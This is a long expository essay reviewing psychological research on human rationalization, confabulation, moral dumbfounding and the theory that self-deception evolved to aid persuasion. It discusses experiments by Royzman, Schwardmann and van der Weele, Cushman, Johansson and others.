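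This is a serious problem for the original interpretation, because the students had reasons but had stopped giving them. It also supports the broader idea that people adapt the reasons they give to their audience, although here the audience led the students to withhold reasons they believed.

The third study tried to measure how common real dumbfounding is. Over several weeks, 53 students gave a verdict on the story and said whether they believed it was harmless and whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong when nobody gets hurt. Only 14 thought both that the act was harmless and that harmless violations are acceptable. Four of these had still condemned it. In interviews, one of the four changed her verdict, another changed her general principle, and a third explained that he had only been describing what society thinks. The fourth admitted the inconsistency but did not resolve it. Royzman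 and colleagues therefore put the rate of dumbfounding at 1 in 53, or about 2%.

That figure is too low an estimate of how often people without reasons keep their verdicts, because it counts 39 students whom the criteria had already ruled out. Among the 14 who could have qualified, the rate was 7%, but with so few students the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about a third. According to the lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding*, Haidt and colleagues had also predicted more dumbfounding over harmless acts than over harmful ones, a prediction that Royzman and colleagues did not test.

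A deeper problem is that the direction of cause is unclear. In the third study, condemning the act correlated at 0.60 with doubting that the relationship would survive unharmed, and at about 0.30 with disgust. Disgust no longer predicted condemnation once the researchers controlled for this doubt. This fits the view that people condemn incest because they expect it to do harm. But people may also expect harm because they have already condemned the act, and Royzman and colleagues accept that this could have happened in their second study.

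Later experiments have found dumbfounding more often. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) reported that 20% of a college sample and 16% of an online sample admitted having no reason for their judgement. Including people who simply declared the act wrong without support raised the rates to 32% and 24%. In *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020), the same team replied to Royzman and colleagues that endorsing a reason is not enough to show that it guides a person's judgement. They are right, since people can recognise a respectable reason when someone offers it. Mentioning the reason unprompted and applying it to similar cases would be better evidence. A further study found dumbfounding at varying rates in China, India, and North Africa and the Middle East.

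So dumbfounding probably occurs, but less often than the first experiment suggested. It can also be explained without comparing reasoning to a lawyer or appealing to reputation. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* points out that people seldom discuss taboo acts. They learn to call incest wrong and change the subject, so they get little practice explaining why.

### Confabulation in company

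Nisbett and Wilson thought that people who misreport their reasons are guessing at causes. Some philosophers reply that confabulation is closer to arguing, with people offering whatever would make a choice or belief look right. The way people react to criticism is some evidence for this. Someone who takes an umbrella because she mistakenly thinks it is raining can still explain her behaviour by that belief after she learns it was false. If people who condemned Julie and Mark were only reporting causes, they could likewise say that they had forgotten about the contraception. Instead they look for another reason to support the verdict.

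The psychologist Morris Moscovitch described a more striking case in 1995. A 61-year-old man with a damaged memory had been married for over thirty years but said it had been about four months. When asked how he could then have four grown-up children, he said they were adopted. His answer defended the belief against an objection rather than explaining how he had come to hold it.

This view extends Mercier and Sperber's theory by treating confabulation as a product of the same ability that people use to argue. The speaker need not be thinking about reputation. *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge* proposes a different motive: people want to have met an obligation to know and state the reasons that moved them. On that account, a confabulator tries and fails to identify a real motive, whereas if confabulation is a kind of argument, the process that produces it hardly depends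 on whether the motive was real.

The evidence does not clearly favour either view over Nisbett and Wilson's. In their experiment on the job applicant, outsiders with no judgement of their own to defend were about as accurate as the readers about what had influenced the readers' judgements. This is what we would expect if both groups relied on shared theories about people, but such theories do not explain the man with the adopted children.

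Bortolotti (2017) argues that when people confabulate, their ill-grounded explanations often lead them to adopt other ill-grounded beliefs. In an example from the essay *Confabulation*, an employer prefers Tim to Arya and cites Tim's confidence and experience. Arya is just as confident and experienced, and the preference actually comes from the employer's negative associations with Arya's ethnicity and appearance. The explanation preserves the employer's image as a competent decision maker and makes the bias harder to detect.

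### Choosing what is easy to defend

If people expect to justify themselves, they may favour whichever option is easiest to defend, like the shoppers who choose the complicated gadget. Psychologists call this *reason-based choice*. In a 1992 experiment by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir, students imagined that they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. Of those told to imagine they had passed, 54% bought the holiday, as did 57% of those told to imagine they had failed. But when students would not learn the result for two days, only 32% bought it, and 61% preferred to pay $5 to keep the offer open until then. Most students apparently wanted the holiday whether they passed or failed. Those who knew their result could justify going as a celebration or a consolation, but those still waiting had no definite reason to go.

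This shows that people like to have a reason, but not that they want it for other people. Mercier and Sperber suggest four ways to test whether reasoning is responsible for a bad choice of this kind:

- Making people answerable for their decision should strengthen the effect.
- Giving them a distracting mental task should weaken it, because they have less capacity left for finding reasons.
- Other animals should not make the same mistake.
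- The justifications people give should match their choices and sound fairly convincing to others.

Research on shopping supports the prediction about answerability. Suppose a shopper is torn between a cheap camera and a better one, and the shop adds a third that costs more than the better camera and takes worse pictures. More people then choose the better camera, perhaps because they can now say that it is clearly better than the third. The marketing researcher Itamar Simonson reported in 1989 that this effect tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choice to others.

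An audience can also improve people's thinking. In a 1999 review of experiments, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that the effect of accountability depends on what people know about the audience and when they learn they will have to answer to it. People who know the audience's views in advance tend to shift their own towards them. Haidt cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which people expected to discuss an issue with a partner whose views they knew. They shifted their stated views towards the partner's before the discussion began.

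People are more likely to think self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know, because they have to prepare for objections from any side. Lerner and Tetlock found this most likely when the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, and wants to know how people decided, not just what they decided. People who commit themselves before learning that they are accountable tend to defend what they have already done.

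An earlier experiment by Tetlock shows why timing matters. People read the evidence in a murder case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. They usually gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Those who knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict did not show this bias, but those who found out only afterwards did. By then they had already interpreted the evidence, and learning that they would have to justify their verdict did not change that interpretation.

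Most people who explain their own conduct are in the unfavourable position because they are asked after they have acted. Anna's colleague asks her the morning after the party, when Anna can only defend herself. Even if she had thought self-critically beforehand, this would mainly have improved her decision, and she might still not have known what was keeping her on the sofa.

### Does reputation explain enough?

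Dogramaci doubts that managing a reputation counts as an evolved function, because it is only an immediate effect of giving reasons. People eat to relieve hunger, but an evolutionary explanation of eating also has to mention that food supplies energy. Similarly, saying that people give reasons to manage their reputations leaves out what they gain from managing them.

Dogramaci also finds the proposed benefits puzzling. Mercier and Sperber say that justifications help people to know what to expect of one another, decide whom to trust and coordinate their actions. Yet they say that the reasons people give are mostly not their real motives. Dogramaci asks how anyone could benefit from advertising motives they did not have, and how listeners could use those stated motives to choose trustworthy partners.

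Mercier and Sperber's account of cooperation answers the first complaint. People with good reputations attract partners, and people with partners do better. This benefit explains why people give reasons to protect their reputations, much as getting energy explains why they eat. It doesn't explain what listeners gain.

The best defense of listeners is that a false account of the past can still help them predict what the speaker will do. Anna's excuse is wrong about why she stayed at home, but listeners can infer from it that she thinks missing the party needs an excuse, takes early shifts seriously, and will probably stay in before the next one. Mercier and Sperber mention that people also use reasons to express commitments. A colleague who cannot produce an acceptable reason, or sees no need for one, may well be less reliable.

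This reply works only if speakers usually keep to the reasons they give. In the *Précis*, Mercier and Sperber argue for the benefits of justification but don't measure them. They would need evidence that people who justify themselves well attract more partners, and that listeners who attend to justifications choose better partners.

The commentator Karolina Prochownik suggested that reasons might also have evolved to show which group a person belongs to. Mercier and Sperber replied that people do use reasons in this way, but that a plain opinion or a religious symbol also shows group membership, so this use need not have shaped reasoning. One could object that the same argument applies to protecting one's reputation, since people also do that with apologies, gifts and favours. The likely answer is that a reason does something these cannot. Anna's excuse changes what her colleagues think she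 did, whereas an apology concedes that she behaved badly.

Dogramaci also asks why reasoning should have only social functions, since hunter-gatherers would surely have benefited from reasoning well on their own. Mercier and Sperber's narrow definition of reasoning partly answers this, because people solve most private problems, such as judging whether an animal is dangerous, with other kinds of inference. But a lone hunter could still gain by weighing reasons fairly.

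### When others can check

Whether people need accurate explanations to keep a good reputation depends largely on how likely a false one is to be exposed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anna gains 10 points of goodwill if her excuse is never exposed and loses 40 if it is, while admitting that she couldn't face the party would gain her 2. If *p* is the probability of exposure, the excuse gains her 10(1 − *p*) − 40*p*, or 10 − 50*p*, points on average, which is more than 2 when *p* is below 16%. The probability might be 5% with colleagues she rarely meets, for an average gain of 7.5 points, and 50% with colleagues who share her shifts and her social life, for an average loss of 15.

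However, her colleagues can check whether she keeps to her rule, but not whether it kept her at home that Wednesday. She can pass the check by staying in before early shifts from now on. Checks on later conduct therefore reward consistency, even if the explanation of the past was inaccurate. Changes in later behaviour like hers are central to the psychologist Fiery Cushman's rival account of rationalization.

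Accuracy matters more when the real cause keeps affecting the speaker's behavior and the speaker cannot easily control it. If Anna dreads small talk, she will probably also miss parties before her days off, and her excuse will not explain those absences. Knowing the real cause would let her give an explanation that still fits what she does next month.

Accuracy matters most when other people will act on the explanation. Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong dose and says that the label was hard to read, when in fact a conversation had distracted her. If the hospital redesigns its labels and she makes the same mistake again, her colleagues will doubt her account. A nurse who expects this has a good reason to find out what went wrong. She may still fail, because wanting to know the cause does not give her access to it.

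## Self-deception as an aid to persuasion

In his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Robert Trivers suggested that natural selection could favour self-deception, leaving people usefully ignorant like the press secretary in Kurzban's analogy. He reasoned that where animals deceive one another, selection favours those that can spot deception. It should then also favour deceivers who are unaware of some of their own motives, because they are less likely to reveal them.

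Trivers later developed the idea with the psychologist William von Hippel. *Self-deception* means holding a favourable false belief because of a bias in how one gathers, interprets or remembers information. In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011), von Hippel and Trivers argue that it evolved because it helps people deceive others.

Suppose Omar is selling a car whose gearbox sometimes grinds. If he knows the gearbox is failing but tells a buyer the car runs well, he may fidget or hesitate. Keeping track of both the truth and his story while he answers her questions also takes effort. If she later discovers the fault, she will treat him as a cheat. But if Omar has come to believe that the car runs well, he shows no signs of lying and has only one version of events to remember. If the buyer discovers the fault, she may also forgive what looks like an honest mistake. Von Hippel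 and Trivers add that people who overrate themselves display more confidence than they should, and that confidence brings many social advantages.

If the theory is right, it also answers Dogramaci's objection to the argumentative theory, because people would tend to believe the claims they benefit from spreading.

### How one mind can deceive itself

To deceive the buyer, Omar must know something she doesn't. To deceive himself in the same way, he would have to both know and not know that the gearbox was failing, and fall for a trick while planning it. Mele (1997) argues in *Real self-deception* that this puzzle arises only because people model self-deception on the deception of others. On Mele's view, self-deception need not be intentional, and the person need not both believe and disbelieve the same thing.

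Self-deception requires only ordinary bias. Omar can avoid hearing the bad news by putting off taking the car to a mechanic. When the gearbox grinds, he can blame the cold weather. A month later he may remember the many smooth journeys better than the few rough ones. Each step leaves him with a better opinion of the car than the evidence supports, but no part of him has to know the truth and hide it from the rest. He only has to take unwelcome information a little less seriously than welcome information. The economist David Huffman and colleagues found a bias of this kind in managers, who misremembered feedback on their past performance in ways that kept them overconfident.

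Von Hippel and Trivers go further and suggest that the mind can also store an accurate version out of conscious reach. People may have unconscious memories or attitudes that differ from their conscious ones. This could help Omar, who might avoid long journeys without quite knowing why. But the theory does not depend on it, because someone who never learned the truth has no knowledge to conceal.

Some critics object to the term "self-deception". Kurzban thinks a mind made up of many specialised systems contains no single self to deceive, and Mercier, in Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, calls the concept misleading for much the same reason. Others reserve the term for holding two contradictory beliefs at once, which almost no experiment has shown. These disagreements are mainly about words. The evolutionary claim requires only a bias that responds to what people have to convince others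 of, and researchers can test for that bias whatever they call it.

### When it pays to believe a falsehood

A simple model shows what the theory requires. Suppose that a speaker gains *b* if a hearer believes a false claim and loses *c* if the hearer catches it. Hearers catch a liar with probability *d* and a self-deceiver with probability *d′*. The self-deceiver also bears a cost *e* from acting on a false belief, because Omar, for example, may break down on the motorway. Their average gains are then:

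- for the liar, (1 − *d*)*b* − *dc*
- for the self-deceiver, (1 − *d′*)*b* − *d′c* − *e*

Subtracting the liar's gain from the self-deceiver's shows that self-deception is the better policy when (*d* − *d′*)(*b* + *c*) is greater than *e*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *b* is 10, *c* is 20 and *e* is 4. If hearers catch 30% of liars and 10% of self-deceivers, the gap of 0.2 is worth 0.2 × 30, or 6 points, which is more than *e*, so Omar does better to deceive himself. If they catch only 15% of liars and still 10% of self-deceivers, the gap of 0.05 is worth 1.5 points, and he does better to lie. The two policies do equally well when the gap is about 0.13.

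This calculation leaves out the lighter punishment for honest mistakes. If hearers penalise a self-deceiver by a smaller amount *c′*, the benefit of self-deception rises by *d′*(*c* − *c′*). In the example, halving the penalty to 10 adds only 1 point because hearers catch so few self-deceivers, which is too little to make self-deception worthwhile when the gap is 0.05. Lighter punishment matters more when hearers often discover the truth.

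The gap depends on how hearers detect falsehoods. A buyer who has a mechanic inspect the car will find the fault whatever Omar believes, so inspections raise *d* and *d′* together and give self-deception no advantage. Sincerity protects a speaker only from hearers who judge by the speaker's manner. Hearers often have little other evidence when people explain their own motives, and a mistaken belief about why one skipped a party probably does less harm than a mistaken belief about a gearbox. The condition may therefore be easiest to meet for beliefs about one's own reasons. However, most experiments have studied beliefs about ability or public facts, because researchers can check those against a correct answer.

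### Does expecting to persuade change beliefs?

The theory holds that expecting to persuade others causes people to deceive themselves by forming more favourable beliefs, and that these beliefs make them more persuasive. Either claim could be true without the other.

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested both with 288 people in Munich. The participants took an intelligence test and were ranked in groups of four. Half then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing an interviewer that they had come in the top two of their group, while the other half did not yet know about the interviews. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of being in the top two, under a payment rule that made an honest estimate the most profitable.

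Participants who expected to be interviewed put their chances of being in the top two at 62.0% on average, against 57.8% for the others. Exactly half of the participants had to be in the top two, so both groups were overconfident. The prospect of persuading someone accounts for about a third of the interviewees' overconfidence, and the remainder evidently arose without it.

The difference was barely statistically significant, and it is not significant without one person in the comparison group who estimated 5%. But a follow-up experiment with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%, which makes it much less likely that the original result was a fluke.

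*Strategically delusional* (Soldà, Ke and colleagues, 2020) found a similar effect when participants had to persuade others in writing. People who expected to do this overestimated their test performance more, and when they could gather information about how they had done, they searched in ways that tended to bring flattering feedback. This supports the idea that biased search is one route to self-deception. However, the effect on beliefs was small, since they overestimated their scores by only about two-thirds of a correct answer more than the comparison group, on a scale from 0 to 31.

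Competitive debating provides a test outside the laboratory, because organisers assign speakers to a side at random. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. The debaters learned the topic and their side 15 minutes before speaking, and could not look anything up. Just before each debate, they estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true. In a debate on free movement within the European Union, for example, one statement concerned how many British people thought Europe's border-free area did the UK more harm than good. Debaters also estimated how likely their side was to win most of the other debates on the same topic, whose outcomes did not depend on their own skill.

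After only 15 minutes of preparation, debaters on opposing sides differed by 7.2 percentage points on the facts and by 5.9 points on which side would win. Before the debate, the side they were arguing made no clear difference to how they divided money between charities. Their views did not converge after an hour of hearing the opposing arguments. The gap was then 5.1 points on the facts and 7.9 points on which side would win, and neither change was large enough to rule out chance. Raising the prize for an accurate answer from €5 to €50 did not clearly reduce the bias. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias about the facts, but just as much about which side would win.

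These effects are real but modest. Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that theirs were about 21% as large as the average in seven earlier laboratory studies. They suggest this may be because journals favour striking results and laboratory researchers choose unusually divisive topics. The only one of the earlier studies that they knew had been repeated exactly was a 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues, in which pairs of people took opposite sides in an imaginary lawsuit. Pairs who knew their sides before reading the case disagreed more about a fair settlement than pairs who learned their sides afterwards. Everyone had the same reason to argue, so knowing their side must have affected how people read the evidence. When Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the experiment in 2019, the effect was about half the original size.

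### Side effect or strategy?

A bias that appears when people prepare to persuade may not have evolved to help them do so. The debaters had spent their 15 minutes thinking mainly of arguments for their own side. Schwardmann and colleagues found that this partly explains the change in the debaters' beliefs, apparently because they did not allow for how one-sided their preparation had been. If so, myside bias could produce self-persuasion as a side effect, even if natural selection never favoured false beliefs themselves.

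The Munich experiment is harder to explain this way. Participants gave their estimates soon after hearing about the interviews, before they had received instructions for them, and had little to prepare. Schwardmann and van der Weele also found that the effect tended to be stronger among people who thought that confidence helps in an interview, as expected if they were boosting their confidence to persuade. But this result was only marginally significant, and the researchers asked about this belief after the interviews, which might already have changed it.

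If self-deception is an aid to persuasion, a speaker would do best to drop the false belief once the hearer has gone, because from then on it brings only the cost *e*. But when debaters answered questions about the same topics on the second day of the online tournaments, after arguing about at least one unrelated topic, the gap between the sides was still about 80% of what it had been just after the debates.

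The debating study also gives a rough idea of *e*. Judges at the online tournaments, who had no side to defend, had a 69.3% chance of winning the prize for accuracy, while debaters had about 65%. With a €50 prize, bias therefore cost a debater about €2 on average. That is a small loss compared with the benefit of winning a tournament, but a false belief may do far more harm when people base medical or financial decisions on it.

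### Do sincere believers persuade better?

To find out whether confidence makes people more persuasive, researchers have to vary it independently of ability and personality. Confident people may also be better looking or more outgoing, and hearers may be responding to that. Schwardmann and van der Weele dealt with this by giving interviewees unreliable feedback. A computer showed each of them a ball whose colour indicated whether they had come in the top two, and it was right three times out of four. Some people therefore got good or bad news that didn't match their results. Among people who had done equally well, chance determined who got good news and so became more confident.

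Each interviewee then faced four interviewers in turn and said in a single sentence how likely they were to have come in the top two. Interviewers had a few seconds to study the person's face and body language, and could earn money by judging accurately. In the sessions where the interviewers had no special training, each extra percentage point of an interviewee's private confidence raised the interviewers' estimates by about 0.32 points. The figure was still 0.29 after the researchers accounted for the number the interviewee had stated, which suggests that a confident manner also helped.

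This is the best evidence that private confidence persuades people, though the good news may also have put interviewees in a better mood, which may have made them more convincing. Most interviewees still claimed a higher chance than they privately believed they had, so the experiment does not show that self-deception replaces lying. When their private confidence rose by one point, the chance they claimed rose by only about a quarter of a point, so confident interviewees mostly told smaller lies.

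The benefit also looks small when one combines the two halves of the experiment. Expecting an interview raised confidence by 4.2 points, and each point of confidence added 0.32 points to the interviewers' rating, so self-deception would have improved an interviewee's rating by only about 1.3 points out of 100.

In the follow-up experiment, Schwardmann and van der Weele tested for this combined effect directly. They told some interviewees about the interviews before asking for their estimates and told others only afterwards. They found no evidence that those told in advance did better in the interviews. But the difference in confidence had almost disappeared by the end of the interviews, perhaps because the others had raised their opinions of themselves as soon as they heard about the interviews. Both groups may therefore have been deceiving themselves. An effect of about one point would also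 have been very hard to detect.

In *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) observed every step in a single experiment. They asked 306 people online to write a persuasive speech about a fictional man called Mark. Some would earn a bonus for making Mark seem likeable and others for making him seem unlikeable, while the rest wrote whatever they thought of him. Before writing, everyone watched a series of short videos about Mark and could stop at any break. Some viewers first saw him return a lost wallet and recycle, and later saw him punch a friend and catcall. Others saw the bad behaviour first.

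According to Scientific American, people who had to praise Mark stopped watching sooner when the good videos came first. They also came to like him more, and other participants found their speeches more convincing. The same happened in reverse among people who had to criticise him. Von Hippel says the steps Trivers had outlined "all lined up in one study".

Events happened in the order the theory predicts, but the last step has another explanation. Someone who has seen mostly good behaviour has better material for a speech praising Mark, whether or not they believe it. Readers also could not see the writers' faces or hear their voices, so sincerity cannot have helped by removing nervous habits. The same is true of the experiment by Soldà and colleagues, in which people who had become more confident wrote more persuasive messages. Both experiments suggest that biased beliefs can help people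 persuade, but not that they do so by hiding the signs of a lie. Debaters scored higher when they happened to agree with the side they had to argue, but this may be because they knew more arguments for it.

### How well people spot lies

The psychologist Aldert Vrij objects that a liar gains little by becoming sincere if hearers can hardly tell liars from honest speakers. In his commentary on von Hippel and Trivers's theory, *Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive* (2011), he argues that they provide no evidence that people are good at detecting lies, and that the existing research contradicts them. Vrij also points out that people who believe their own stories are not lying. This is true, and von Hippel and Trivers can accept it, because they think sincerity is what protects the speaker.

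The research is discouraging for the theory. In a large review published in 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people correctly classify statements as true or false about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If half the statements are lies, hearers suspect liars only 8 percentage points more often than they suspect honest speakers. At best, a self-deceiver looks exactly like an honest speaker, so the largest possible gap between *d* and *d′* is 0.08. With the numbers used earlier, that gap gains the speaker 2.4 points, less than the 4 points that self-deception loses. Hearers would have to be right about 57% of the time for the gain to equal the loss.

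Von Hippel and Trivers reply that such experiments underestimate people's ability to catch liars, because the hearers are usually strangers and little depends on whether they are right. Liars outside the laboratory often have to deceive a partner or friend who knows how they normally behave, and having a lot to lose may make them nervous. Vrij finds these reasons unconvincing.

People's familiarity with one another supports the theory less than it may seem to. A husband who believes his own story about working late won't give himself away by looking away as he tells it, but his wife can still expose him by ringing the office. Ancestral humans knew a great deal about one another's affairs, so they may have caught many liars through facts and gossip. It is unclear how many they caught by watching faces.

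High stakes help the theory more. If *b* and *c* both double while *e* stays at 4, the break-even gap falls from about 0.13 to 0.07, and even the 8-point advantage found in the laboratory is enough. Vrij's objection is therefore strongest for small everyday lies and weaker for rare, serious ones, provided that the harm from believing one's own lie rises more slowly than the stakes.

There is little direct evidence on whether stakes make listeners better at catching liars. In an experiment by Michèle Belot and Jeroen van de Ven, buyers and sellers met face to face with money at stake. Buyers spotted dishonest sellers more often than chance would predict, but fuller interaction did not seem to help them much.

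Schwardmann and van der Weele tried to make some hearers better at detecting lies. In a third of the sessions of their main experiment, interviewers first completed a three-minute tutorial on signs such as fidgeting and face-touching. If sincerity protects people from skilled hearers, interviewees' private confidence should have mattered more in these sessions. But it seemed to have no effect, and the trained interviewers appeared to recognise who had really done well. Only 7 of the 48 interviewees in these sessions had received misleading feedback, which is too few to separate the effect of confidence from that of ability, so the result isn't evidence for or against the theory.

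### Comfort and motivation

Most psychologists and economists have explained self-deception by what it does for the self-deceiver. Thinking well of oneself is pleasant and may reduce anxiety, and a runner who overestimates her chances may train harder. On this view, false beliefs may also help people persuade others, but only as a side effect.

This explains some behaviour better than Trivers's theory does. Some people at risk of a serious disease avoid testing, even though a test could help them plan their lives. They have no obvious audience to persuade, but a desire to avoid frightening news easily explains their choice. Von Hippel and Trivers could reply that a capacity that evolved for persuasion may also operate when nobody is listening. That is possible. But if the theory allows self-deception with or without an audience, only a difference between the two cases can count as evidence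 for it, and the Munich experiments did find one.

Supporters of Trivers's theory have a good argument against the idea that self-deception evolved for comfort. Pleasant feelings do not by themselves help anyone survive or reproduce, so natural selection would not favour a harmful false belief just because it felt good. They also argue that if the benefit were motivation, selection could have made people more motivated without distorting their beliefs. But the same argument could be made against persuasion, since selection could have produced liars who stay calm without deceiving themselves. Selection does not always produce the most direct solution, and neither side has shown that the solution it proposes was easier to evolve.

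Von Hippel and other researchers compared the explanations more directly by following almost 1,000 Australian schoolboys for two years. Scientific American reports that boys who overrated their athletic ability or intelligence did not go on to have better mental health, or to do better at sport or schoolwork. Of these boys, only those who overrated their athletic ability became more popular. The researchers suggest that sport may have mattered more to the boys' status.

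That explanation came after the result, and since nobody assigned the boys their level of confidence, something else may have caused both the confidence and the popularity. Still, the study bears on Mercier's concern that overconfidence may backfire in the long run as people discover the truth. Schoolmates have plenty of chances to see how well a boy plays football, yet two years of watching apparently did not make the overconfident boys less popular.

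## When an invented reason starts to guide behaviour

A reason that did not cause a person's behaviour when they first gave it can still affect what they do later. Anna gave her early shift as the reason she missed the leaving party, but it was not the cause. Suppose an old friend then invites her to dinner the night before another early shift. She declines because she now thinks of herself as someone who stays in before early shifts. She would have gone if she had never made the excuse.

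Von Hippel and Trivers treat false beliefs of this kind as a drawback that people accept because the beliefs help them persuade others. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that adopting an invented reason often benefits the person directly. Cushman uses "rationalization" to mean working out, after acting, which beliefs and desires would have made the act sensible, and then often adopting them.

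### Learning from one's own actions

People do many things out of instinct, imitation or habits reinforced by past rewards, without considering the consequences. Natural selection, culture and experience have shaped such behaviour, so it tends to suit people's circumstances even when they have no reason in mind. For example, pregnant and nursing women in Fiji traditionally avoid certain seafood, most of which is toxic. Cushman thinks most of them are just following the custom. If one of these women asks herself why she avoids the seafood and concludes that it must be dangerous, her belief about the seafood will be largely correct, even though danger was not her motive.

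Priya, for example, always puts a hot glass dish on a folded towel instead of the stone worktop, because she grew up watching her father do it. When her flatmate asks why, she considers what would make the towel worth the trouble. Suppose she initially gives a 20% chance that cold stone cracks hot glass, a 5% chance that the dish would mark the stone, and a 75% chance that neither is true. She thinks a sensible person would use a towel 90% of the time if either were true, but only 10% if neither were. Multiplying each initial chance by the matching chance of using a towel gives 0.18, 0.045 and 0.075, which add up to 0.3. She now puts the chance that cold stone cracks hot glass at 0.18 / 0.3, or 60%.

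Psychologists call this *inverse planning* and use it to model how people infer others' beliefs from their actions. Cushman suggests that rationalization approximates it, though people need not do any arithmetic. Priya's answer played no part in what she did, because she would have copied her father whatever she believed about glass. But such an explanation, which Cushman calls a "useful fiction", can now guide her in situations where she never saw what he did. She lets the dish cool before rinsing it under the cold tap, and she warns her flatmate not to move it straight from the oven to the freezer.

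An invented reason is useful only if the original behaviour was sensible. Someone who knows the biscuits are in the kitchen but absent-mindedly walks into the living room would gain nothing by deciding that they must be in the living room. Cushman expects people to discount obvious mistakes, so that someone who jumps at a rubber snake does not conclude that rubber snakes are dangerous. Cushman leaves open how people distinguish a mistake from a sound instinct.

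Habits are a harder case than instincts or customs, because the experience that taught someone to reach for the light switch should also have taught them what the switch does. The philosophers Samantha Berthelette and Christopher Kalbach therefore object that when a habit works, the person usually had the relevant belief all along. Cushman answers that people may have forgotten the experience, or never put its lesson into words. A tennis player who habitually runs to the net after serving may not think of this as a tactic until she explains it, and can then use it in planning.

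### Does the benefit come from other people?

Altay and Mercier (2020) agree that rationalization evolved, but think that it mainly protects people's reputations. They can also explain why Anna turns down dinner: her excuse committed her to a rule, and she would look bad if she broke it. They cite experiments in which people were more likely to rationalize what they had done in public than what they had done in private. Briley and colleagues found that having to justify a decision made people in Hong Kong more likely to choose a compromise option and people in the United States less likely to. Altay and Mercier take this as evidence that people look for whatever those around them will accept. Cushman could reply that the two groups drew on different customs, each of which may have worked well locally.

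Altay and Mercier also argue that Cushman's theory cannot explain why only humans rationalize, since other animals have instincts and habits too. However, Cushman cites evidence that other primates change their preferences to match their choices, so at least this part of rationalization does not seem to require an audience that asks for reasons.

Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka (2020) argue that rationalization sometimes improves decisions by making beliefs *less* accurate, and that it may help mainly by making people more predictable to others, as Anna's excuse did.

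In his reply to the commentaries, Cushman accepts much of this. He separates self-serving rationalization, which social aims such as group cohesion probably explain better, from rationalization that improves a person's own thinking. He also counts communication as a benefit, since someone with a peanut allergy learns more from "I eat these cookies because I love the peanuts in them" than from "Eat these cookies!" This compromise is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test unless researchers can say in advance which kind of rationalization a particular excuse is.

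The philosophers Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel think that Cushman neglects the most familiar kind of rationalization. In their example, a cashier hands Dana $20 in change instead of $1. She tells herself that he is a fool who once sold her a damp newspaper, so she may as well keep the money. She would have thought it plainly wrong if anyone else had done the same. Dana reasons *before* she acts, and she might have returned the money if she had found no excuse. The excuse may therefore have helped to cause the act, although greed made her look for one. Ellis and Schwitzgebel add that arguing with someone like Dana is frustrating because she will replace any reason that others refute. In reply, Cushman accepts that rationalization can often come before an act.

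### Is rationalization rare?

Other commentators, writing alongside Cushman, doubt that rationalization is common. One of Cushman's main examples is an experiment in which researchers tricked people into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations. People then gave a higher rating to the destination they had supposedly chosen, but the commentators point out that the average increase was only 0.08 points on a six-point scale. They also note that most of the Fijian mothers interviewed said the forbidden seafood could harm their babies, so the mothers were not merely following custom. This weakens the example but does not refute the theory, since a mother could have adopted that belief to make sense of a custom she already followed. To settle this, researchers would have to find out whether the mothers held the belief before they began following the custom.

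The commentators' best evidence also comes from taking a reason away to see whether the judgment changes. They asked people whether it would be wrong to push one person to his death to save five others. In the first study 81% said yes, and nearly half of them explained that the victim had nothing to do with the situation. In a second study the person who would be pushed had tried to kill the five, and only 27% thought it wrong to push him. The reason people gave seems to have influenced their verdicts. But the change did more than remove the victim's innocence, because it also made him guilty of attempted murder.

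### Explaining oneself when nobody will ask

The theories make different predictions about people who are alone. If rationalization mainly protects reputations, people should do it less when nobody will learn what they did, and feel free to ignore an invented reason that nobody else has heard. If it helps people learn from their own behaviour, they should do it in private too, and it should usually leave them with true beliefs.

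An experimenter could teach people a useful routine by imitation, ask half of them to explain it in a note that they then destroy, and give everyone a new problem that the routine does not cover. Cushman's theory predicts that those who wrote a note would do better on the new problem. Because trying to explain anything might sharpen people's thinking, the experiment would also need a group that explains an arbitrary routine, and the first group of note-writers should do better than this group too. Even that result would not be decisive, because people may imagine an audience when they are alone, and a skill that evolved for use on others could later prove useful in private.

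### After defending a choice one did not make

Secretly swapping people's choices lets researchers study what happens after someone defends a choice they never made. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) showed 40 people pairs of faces, swapped some of their choices and asked for reasons. Later in the same session, people chose again from the same pairs. When there had been no swap, they picked the same face again 93.3% of the time, compared with 56.6% after a swap. When they had not noticed the swap, the figure was 43.8%, so they picked the face they had first rejected more than half the time.

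This design avoids a flaw in older research on whether choosing something makes people like it more. Suppose someone rates two paintings about equally, chooses one and then rates it higher. Choosing it may have raised her opinion of it, or she may have slightly preferred it all along and the first rating didn't show it. Chen and Risen found the same apparent change even when people gave both ratings before they chose. In the swap experiments, the experimenter decides at random which choices to reverse, so hidden preferences cannot explain the difference between the reversed choices and the rest.

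People also spent longer looking at the face they had supposedly chosen, and familiarity can make a face more attractive. To test this, Johansson and colleagues had another 20 people hold the rejected face for ten seconds without being misled about their choice. These people repeated their original choice 78.3% of the time, while a matching group did so 61.6% of the time after a swap. The difference is only just statistically significant, but it suggests that familiarity doesn't fully explain the effect. Everyone in the swap group believed they had chosen the face and gave reasons for choosing it, so the experiment cannot show whether the invented reasons contributed.

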